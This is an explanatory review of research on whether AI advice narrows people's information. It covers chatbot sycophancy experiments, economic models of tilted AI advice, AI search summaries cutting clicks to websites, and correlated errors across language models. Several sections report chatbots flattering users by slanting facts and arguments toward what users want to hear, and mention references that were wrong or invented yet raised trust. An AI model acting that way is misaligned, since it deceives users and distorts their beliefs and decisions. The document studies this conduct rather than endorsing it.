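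Huq and colleagues measured how strongly people clustered with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. When suggestions took account of the whole group, clustering fell by 0.135 points over four rounds, a clear improvement on no help. Suggestions based only on the participant's own opinion made no reliable difference to clustering compared with no help (p = 0.61).

Individual help made the groups' opinions drift further apart than they did without help. But participants with individual help also gained more conversation partners, so it didn't simply isolate them. Since people rarely changed their opinions during the sessions, the effects came mostly from who talked to whom. The abstract's claim that individual help led users to segregate into like-minded groups is stronger than these results.

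### Why seeing through the tilt isn't enough

A user who knows that her chatbot tends to agree with her might try to correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how well such correction works. In the model, the AI knows more than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its objective gives weight to both accuracy and how well off she believes she is, so it can gain by tilting its message towards what she would like to be true. For example, someone who favours a tax cut might get an overly optimistic forecast of its effect on growth.

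In Egorov and Sonin's model, a user can't completely correct for the AI's tilt, even if she knows about it. The AI's messages also vary less with the facts, and she can't recover information that a message doesn't contain. She could correct for a tilt of a fixed amount. If the manager knew that her chatbot always added 10 million euros to its estimate of the Polish market, she could subtract 10 million without losing any information.

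The following numbers illustrate the problem but aren't from the model. Suppose that the market is worth 20, 40 or 60 million euros, with equal probability, and the chatbot has access to the true figure. An honest chatbot reports that figure. A tilted one reports 20 when the market is worth 20, but 60 when it is worth 40 or 60.

| True size (million euros) | Honest report | Tilted report | Estimate if she trusts the tilted report | Estimate if she sees through it |
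|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Average: 40 | 40 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 40 |

A manager who trusts the tilted chatbot will overestimate the market by almost 7 million euros on average. A manager who understands the tilt will know that a report of 60 million means the market is either 40 or 60 million, so her best estimate is 50 million. She will be right on average, but she can no longer tell a medium-sized market from a large one. If opening in Poland is profitable only when the market exceeds 45 million, she will probably go ahead whenever the report is 60 million and lose money half the time, a mistake she would never make with honest advice.

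In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please them mistake what it says to please them for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, and the beliefs of people with different preferences diverge. Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need advice may get the least useful advice. Greater sophistication can help users interpret the AI's messages, but it can also make those messages worse.

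Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion is milder when users' preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and matters most when they diverge. This contradicts the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which distortion is worst for people whose wishes and beliefs already agree. One way to understand the result is to imagine that the manager hopes for a large Polish market. If she already expects one, the AI has little to gain by exaggerating its size. If she fears that the market is small, the AI can please her much more by exaggerating.

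This result is theoretical, but it suggests a way to test real chatbots. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers could vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately and use the AI's answers to work out how far it responds to the facts. An opening message such as "I'm leaning towards Poland" isn't enough for this test because it could mean either that the user hopes Poland is a good market or that they expect it to be.

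### The effect of agreement on certainty

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

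People who received approval considered themselves more in the right than people who received disapproval, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for imagined conflicts and about 1 point for real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1 to 1.5 points for imagined conflicts and about half a point for real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

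The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This directly reduces the diversity of the user's information, since she already knows her own side of the quarrel. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair", so they may well have treated the reply as an independent opinion. Telling them the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence.

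However, the experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the differences could have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A group that received no reply would still have shown whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people more certain than they would have been on their own.

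Research on political opinions is similarly uncertain. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people's preference for sycophantic AI, and their failure to notice the sycophancy, could create "echo chambers". But Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the same work as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Attitudes shifted only with models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite, and only sometimes.

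In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule. They compared an ordinary GPT chatbot with feedback designed to confirm or disconfirm participants' guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs.

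### When advice moves people away from their view

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment did include people who received no advice, and its result was quite different. They recruited 1,510 US adults, who each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the task for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

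The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. But the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who talked to the chatbot than among those who had no conversation. The gap shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in one.

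The extra instruction made the chatbot more sycophantic, raising the 29-point difference to 59 points. This weakened the movement away from people's leanings, but even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't significantly widen the gap compared with no conversation.

A slanted answer can broaden what someone knows if the opposing points are new to her. Suppose the manager has thought of four reasons to enter Poland and none against. A chatbot gives her five reasons for and three against, so about 62% of its points favour entering. If she had already thought of four of the five favourable reasons, she has learned one new argument for entering and three against.

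Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result in much the same way, and found some support for this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. It also made them more confident in their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations in these tasks and 0.12 in tasks that depended on personal preferences. So greater confidence after talking to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot has entrenched someone's first opinion.

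Most researchers had expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts to predict the effect, and 82% thought the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

The results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues partly because of the comparison group, but the decisions were also very different. Most people would like to have been right in a quarrel with a friend, while few have much pride invested in a savings problem they first saw five minutes earlier. A chatbot may also have fewer facts to add about a quarrel, because it gets only one side of the story. Conlon and Schwardmann found similar effects in moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks involved things like sharing a few dollars with a stranger. The manager's decision about Poland falls in between, since she may be attached to the plan but the chatbot can tell her things she doesn't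 know.

A chatbot can also change beliefs that people hold firmly. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But Conlon and Schwardmann class the experiment as evidence that developers can build AI to persuade, so it is little evidence of what an ordinary chatbot does when a user mentions a false belief in passing.

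Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether their ordinary chatbot was typical by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Each message described one of the 30 tasks and stated a leaning one way or the other. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, from models available by May 2026. It can't rule out more sycophancy in long conversations, or when the chatbot has a record of what the user has said before.

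The smaller gap between people with opposite leanings is only partly reassuring. People who would otherwise have chosen differently made more similar choices after talking to the chatbot, even if each of them heard new arguments.

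## Does AI advice add to a person's other sources or replace them?

A chatbot with ordinary blind spots can broaden a person's information if she keeps asking other people too, but narrow it if it replaces several of her other sources. Suppose the oven-maker's manager normally asks three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, making them equivalent to about 2.1 independent advisers. If she adds a chatbot that is as accurate as they are, and its errors correlate with theirs at 0.2 too, her four advisers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. If the chatbot instead replaces two of the three people, her two remaining advisers are equivalent to about 1.7, and if it replaces all three, she has only the chatbot.

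A chatbot can give the same answer whether it adds to a person's other sources or replaces them, so researchers can't tell from its answers whether it has narrowed the person's information. That depends on whether the person, once they have an answer, stops opening web pages or calling people they would otherwise have consulted.

### What people stop reading

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They opened a source cited in the summary in about 1% of those visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing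 after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

Searches that trigger a summary tend to be longer than other searches and are more often phrased as questions. The gap in clicks remained when the researchers accounted for this, but they couldn't rule out other differences. They also retrieved the search pages in April, so some may not have matched what people saw in March.

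Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems with an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, while people whose summaries were hidden clicked on 0.61. The summaries reduced clicks by 38%. (The figure in Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* is 39.8%.) People who saw summaries didn't make up for this by searching more often.

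Afterwards, both groups gave similar answers about how easily they had found information and how good the results were. People evidently didn't feel that the summaries had helped them much, or that they had missed anything by reading fewer pages. Surveys about whether AI has replaced people's other sources may therefore miss much of the change.

A third group had to use Google's AI Mode, which answers in a conversation. Those who kept using it clicked on far fewer websites than people using ordinary search. But many others dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who remained may have been unusually happy to let an AI answer for them.

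An AI summary can reduce clicks without reducing the number of sources a reader draws on, because it may combine three pages when the reader would have opened only one. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, most of the clicks that summaries displaced were on the top three results, so without summaries people would mainly have read the most prominent pages. But someone who reads only the summary can't see what it left out.

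### Fewer searches and fewer small websites

Chatbots lead people to other websites less often than search engines do. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was extending web search in ChatGPT to more users. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and with 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions need no website, for example when someone wants help with an email, so this comparison exaggerates how much reading the chatbot replaces.

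A better test is whether people search less after they start using AI. Shi and colleagues compared households that started using ChatGPT with households that started later. New users searched slightly more at first, but by weeks 20 to 30 their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. Households chose when to start, however, and whatever drew them to ChatGPT may also have changed how they searched.

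Shi and colleagues therefore also examined a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households that gained the feature used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their ordinary searching showed no detectable overall change compared with that of earlier users of Google's Gemini. Searches fell by about 36% among households that had searched relatively little before. The estimate for heavier searchers was positive but too imprecise to show a rise. The feature may therefore replace ordinary search mostly for people who already searched less.

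In research described by UCLA Anderson Review, people's total web browsing barely changed after they adopted language models, and their traffic to the 500 largest sites showed no significant decline. The researchers ranked sites by size and divided all web traffic into four equal parts. Seven sites made up the top quarter, while about 4.5 million made up the bottom quarter. Traffic to those small sites fell by 41.8%. A Polish bakers' newsletter mentioning that bakeries lease their ovens would probably be on one of these small sites.

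By contrast, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited more distinct websites after adopting language models, according to a summary in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). Both findings could be true, since someone can visit more sites while loading fewer pages from small ones.

### What people stop asking each other

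Some of the clearest signs that people ask each other fewer questions come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another. Zhang and colleagues cite work by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who found that the number of questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The decline can affect even people who never use a chatbot, because later readers can find answers on a public forum but not in someone else's private chat.

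*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. It compared them with the same articles in other languages, so another change that affected only the English versions could explain part of the decline.

Discussion forums may gain activity, though. Zhang and colleagues studied 105,012 communities on Reddit from January 2024 to July 2025. Their comparison group was sexually explicit communities, which Google includes in ordinary search results but doesn't let AI Overviews cite. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI Overviews.

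The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities where people shared opinions and experiences as in those where they exchanged facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a summary can replace each kind of discussion. Someone can learn the capital of France from a summary, but may still want to hear from residents what living in Paris is like.

AI Mode seems to have weakened this effect. After Google launched it, experience-based communities no longer had faster growth in comments than factual ones, and their advantage in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. An AI that can answer follow-up questions may satisfy people who would otherwise have read what others had written.

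Browsing records can't show whether the manager still phones her friend in Kraków, or whether a patient decided against seeing a second doctor after reading an AI's answer. To learn about these conversations, researchers depend more on what people choose to mention, as in Anthropic's study of personal guidance.

### The sources behind the answers

A person who reads only the AI's answer depends on the sources the AI selected. Chapekis and colleagues note that AI Overviews displayed up to three sources on a computer unless the user asked for more. On a phone, they might display none at first.

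Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, compared the links in AI answers with those in traditional search results. The AI answers linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. They also linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones.

Links can make readers more confident in an AI answer even when they don't check them. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. A reader who sees three links may feel that she has consulted three sources even if she hasn't opened any of them.

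When Shi and colleagues pooled all households, visits that came from ChatGPT links were spread more evenly across websites than visits from Google. Within individual households, though, visits from ChatGPT were no less concentrated than visits from Google, which suggests that different households went to different sites. This is the reverse of the pattern among the twenty managers who switched to one chatbot, where each manager heard more arguments but the group heard fewer. However, these figures cover only the pages people opened, and ChatGPT may have based its answers on other pages.

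AI systems may also favour text that other AI systems wrote. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. The comparison with human judges matters because the AI-written descriptions could simply have been better.

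If search assistants share this preference, a bakery owner's clumsy post about leasing could lose out to a polished market overview that an AI wrote from other overviews. But choosing between two product descriptions is a different task from finding sources for an answer, and the experiment used models that are now old. It is a reason to check how today's assistants select sources, but it doesn't measure how much human-written material they pass over.

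### How other advisers respond

Human advisers may change their advice when they know their clients also use AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* examines this with a mathematical model. In the model, a client must estimate a quantity and receives one recommendation from an institution's adviser, which could be a human expert or a company's own AI system. She may also consult a personal AI. She combines the advice with what she already believes, giving more weight to sources she considers more precise.

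The institution's adviser wants her final estimate to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or whatever suits the institution. He knows how likely she is to ask her AI, and he can predict its answer by asking the same tool. He therefore shifts his recommendation in the opposite direction to offset the AI's influence.

Suppose a consultant believes that the Polish market is worth 40 million euros and expects the manager's chatbot to say 60 million. The manager has no opinion of her own and would give the two estimates equal weight. If he is certain that she will ask the chatbot, he says 20 million, so that the average comes to 40 million. If he is certain that she won't, he says 40 million. If the chances are even, his best recommendation in the model is 36 million. She then settles on 36 million if she listens only to him and 48 million if she also asks the chatbot.

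The more likely the client is to consult her AI, the more the adviser distorts his recommendation. But his own results are worst when he can't be sure whether she will. His expected squared error is zero if she never or always asks the AI, and it is greatest when the probability that she asks is:

probability = 1 − 1/(t + 2)

Here t is the weight she gives the AI relative to the combined weight she gives her adviser and her own beliefs. In the example t is 1, so the consultant does worst if she asks the chatbot two-thirds of the time.

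An AI may therefore add nothing to the client's decision. When the consultant says 20 million to cancel out the chatbot's 60 million, the manager reaches the same estimate she would have reached without the chatbot. This does no harm if the consultant is right. But if the market is worth 60 million, he has cancelled out advice that could have corrected him, and she thinks she has averaged two independent opinions.

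The model probably exaggerates how well distorting the recommendation would work. In the model, the client never suspects the distortion, and real advisers can't predict a chatbot's answer perfectly when it depends on the client's wording and stored conversations. Professional rules may also forbid such distortion. In another version of the model, the adviser always recommends his true target but can pay to become more trusted, for instance by getting a certificate. Wider use of AI makes paying for trust less worthwhile if the AI and the client's own beliefs would already bring her close enough to the target.

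In Ferreira and Li's boardroom model, by contrast, a chief executive who is stuck has to choose between the board and the AI. She first tries to solve a problem herself and checks whether her solution is right. If it is wrong, she has time to get one more answer, but not to check the AI's answer before deciding whether to go to the board. The board is more likely than the AI to solve the problem, but a tough board, unlike a friendly one, will replace an executive who asks for help.

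She will ask the board only if its better advice is worth the risk to her job:

chance that the board is tough ≤ (board's success rate − AI's success rate) × bonus / value of keeping her job

The executive earns the bonus if the problem is solved correctly. A more capable AI makes the right-hand side smaller, so the firm's owners have to choose a friendlier board if they want her to keep asking it for advice. In one of Ferreira and Li's illustrations, the board solves 60% of the problems the executive can't solve, and the AI solves 20%. Without the AI, the owners do best with a board that has a 50% chance of being tough. With the AI, that chance falls to about 28%, partly because the bonus that is best for the owners also falls.

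The executive still consults her directors, but they are less independent and more likely to keep her when the firm could find someone better. This makes the owners worse off. If the AI instead improves the executive's own problem-solving, the firm gains overall, although the board still becomes friendlier. Giving directors AI as well reduces these effects, but reverses them only if it helps directors much more than it helps executives. If the AI becomes at least as good as the board at solving problems, the executive stops consulting the board.

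Ferreira and Li assume some of this replacement in their model. A real executive might ask both a chatbot and a director, and some directors would think better of her for asking. The model applies best where people have little time to check answers and good reason to hide their difficulties.

### When AI supplies a missing perspective

An AI can broaden a specialist's thinking by supplying knowledge from outside her field. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports good evidence of this from an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to an AI assistant.

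Among people who worked alone without AI, research specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, people from both backgrounds produced more balanced proposals. The AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have added.

AI also improved the proposals. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher for quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a colleague therefore made little difference to average quality when a specialist already had AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals that ranked in the top tenth, so a company looking for a few exceptional ideas might still want specialists to work with both a colleague and AI.

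The experiment measured how well people did on one product-development task, so it doesn't show what a company loses if colleagues stop working together for years. An AI can give a research specialist a commercial perspective, but it can't tell her about a customer complaint that nobody has written down. She may hear about that complaint if she regularly works with the sales department.

People who would otherwise ask nobody have less to lose from AI advice, because it doesn't replace another adviser. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate than deciding alone. The owner of a small bakery who has no board and can't afford a consultant may be in a similar position when she decides whether to lease an oven. The oven-maker's manager could also gain from the same chatbot, but she has a sales director, an accountant and a friend in Kraków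 whom she might stop asking.

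## How alike are different AI advisers?

If the oven-maker's manager doubts a chatbot's answer about Poland, she can ask it again or try another company's chatbot. How much this helps depends on how similar the answers tend to be. Sameness within a model means that one model gives much the same answer whenever someone asks, while sameness between models means that different models give much the same answer as each other. A model can be very consistent and still disagree with all the others.

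Good advisers often agree because they are right, so agreement alone isn't worrying. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them. To find out whether one model could correct another, researchers therefore look mainly at the questions that models get wrong.

### Asking the same model again

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested what a group gains from extra copies of one model. Traders in a prediction market bet on uncertain facts, and the price serves as the group's estimate. The researchers set up a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each copy saw the current price and bet play money if it was more confident than the price implied. The copies bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test focused on popular misconceptions, rather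 than on future events. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer.

The copies' errors correlated at 0.70. The formula for the effective number of advisers makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%). Forty copies were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

Trading can't be the main reason the copies made similar errors, because copies that answered separately did too. Across four model families, the errors of copies of the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for a Mistral model. Language models choose their words partly at random, and increasing the randomness made the copies differ more. But at the highest setting that didn't clearly reduce accuracy, ten copies of Llama were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent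 forecasters.

Begin and colleagues also found good evidence that training a model on people's preferences makes its copies more alike. This training rewards the answers that raters liked, which makes other answers less likely. They compared Tülu 3, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

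The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. A manager who asks once is better off with the model after preference training, although she would learn less by repeating the question.

### Asking a different model

Adding a different model helps more than adding another copy of the same one. Begin and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with three other small models from 2024 (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B). Errors had a correlation of 0.40 between different models, so ten advisers with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

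Better-known models may be more alike than these. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, a second model adds about 13% as much as an independent adviser would, compared with about 43% at a correlation of 0.40.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from 2024. Kim and colleagues used the models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Helm, which Stanford researchers run, and one on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

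| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if each chose a wrong answer at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than this | 97.5% | 100% |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten options, while Helm's had four.

Some of the resemblance comes from shared origins. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same base architecture. But one of the closest pairs on Helm came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

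More accurate models also shared more errors. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of the Helm data to estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models' errors may be converging as the models improve.

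Some of these shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong. If a leaderboard lists the wrong answer as correct, the best models will tend to agree on the right one and all lose a point. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, which would make accurate models more likely to choose them.

One smaller comparison doesn't fit the pattern Kim and colleagues found across hundreds of models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated from the desired answer on each of 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, barely correlated (0.12), while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. Good models can evidently make different errors, at least on some tasks, but this result covers only two models.

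### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Advisers can make many of the same errors even if they have learned nothing from each other or from the same sources. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two advisers each get 90% of the easy ones right but 30% of the hard ones, and on any given question their errors are independent.

Each adviser is wrong on 40% of all questions, so if their errors were unrelated overall, both would be wrong on 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which makes 25% overall. The correlation between their errors is:

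(0.25 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375

This is close to the 0.40 correlation that Begin and colleagues found between different models without correcting for difficulty. Difficulty alone less easily explains the 0.68 correlation between copies of the same model, since all the models answered the same kind of question.

Even independent models can often choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This can raise Kim and colleagues' measure, which seems safer because two models that fail a hard question can still choose different wrong answers. Suppose models that get a four-option question wrong choose one wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two independent models that both get it wrong would then choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, which is the figure for Helm.

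Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that judging whether models agree "too much" requires deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new study reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards. It used item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, which estimates each model's ability and the difficulty of each answer option, so it can allow for tempting wrong answers. The method uses these estimates to predict how likely each model is to judge each option correctly. Jo and colleagues then checked whether models still made the same errors more often than predicted.

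Adjusting for question difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement between models. On Helm, the excess nearly vanished, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

However, the method estimates how difficult each question is from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false answer to a question, the method would class that question as hard and find no unexplained agreement. Jo and colleagues showed how serious this problem is by analyzing only OpenAI's models. Those models probably have a lot of training in common, yet their errors looked almost unrelated. The resemblance appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies, which tended to get different questions wrong.

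Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For example, a baseline could assume that certain models were bound to fail a particular question and the rest were bound to answer it correctly. It would fit the data perfectly, so no agreement would count as excessive. They recommend that researchers choose a baseline for theoretical reasons and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable ones.

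Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Helm models were independent or too similar for the method to detect monoculture. They were more confident about the Hugging Face models, which varied more, and conclude that these show some monoculture. The Hugging Face models fell into clusters that matched their developers and model families better than the subjects they were good at.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting wrong answers with a baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. This baseline helps find pairs that are unusually alike, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, because the remaining models make it too.

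The right baseline depends on what the manager wants to know. Why chatbots make the same mistakes hardly matters if she wants to know whether a second one would catch the first one's mistake, but it matters a lot if she is deciding whether to phone her friend in Kraków instead. He may also struggle with a question that is hard for everyone, but he won't necessarily believe a falsehood that the models learned from the same web pages. Comparing models' wrong answers with people's answers to the same questions would help distinguish errors caused by hard questions from errors caused by shared sources.

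### Twenty firms with twenty models

Kim and colleagues also simulated what happens to job applicants when firms use different models to screen them. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The newest models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, dated from 2024. In the simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model scored highest.

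With 20 firms and 20 models, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have been. If they had all used the same model, 75% of applicants would have had no interview. Using different models therefore reduced the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but left it far higher than independent choices would have.

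Nobody wants recruiters to choose at random, though. Twenty perfect recruiters filling the same job would all pick the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. The 20% whom every model rejected therefore includes both unsuitable applicants and suitable ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rejections may be acceptable.

The researchers also rated résumés by hand and compared the models' scores with those ratings. Models from different companies tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for models of average accuracy. This suggests the models shared some misjudgements. But if the human rating of a résumé was too high or too low, all the models would appear wrong in the same direction, so the true correlation may be lower.

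In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one person from the same 60 applicants. Shared preferences couldn't reduce the number of people hired, because every firm filled its position. When all the firms used the same model, those hired ended up at firms they liked better, because the most favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

Of the AI arrangements that Kim and colleagues tried, having all the firms share a single model was the least successful at matching them with the best-rated applicants. The most successful was having each firm use one of the latest models. These models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

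### Similar words and similar ideas

A request for ideas on how to enter the Polish market has no fixed list of correct answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They report detailed results for 25 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

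Researchers compared AI models' answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same meaning should have a similarity close to 1, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

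These scores exaggerate how often the models had the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If one chatbot told the manager to open an office in Warsaw and another told her to find a local distributor, the two answers could easily score as similar.

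Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request were that similar, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Pairs of answers to the same request were therefore still about two to three times as likely to be that similar as pairs known to contain different ideas.

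Different models can also give the same few ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most replied that time is a river. The researchers also described a smaller group of answers about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, label the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%.

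Schaeffer and colleagues then gave nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 81% of the answers mentioned a river. Across 12 topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found. But time was one of the least varied topics, so the river example makes models seem more repetitive than they usually are.

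People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. To show that AI narrows people's ideas, researchers would need to know how varied people's own answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that on creative tasks, different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's answers did.

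### The range of facts

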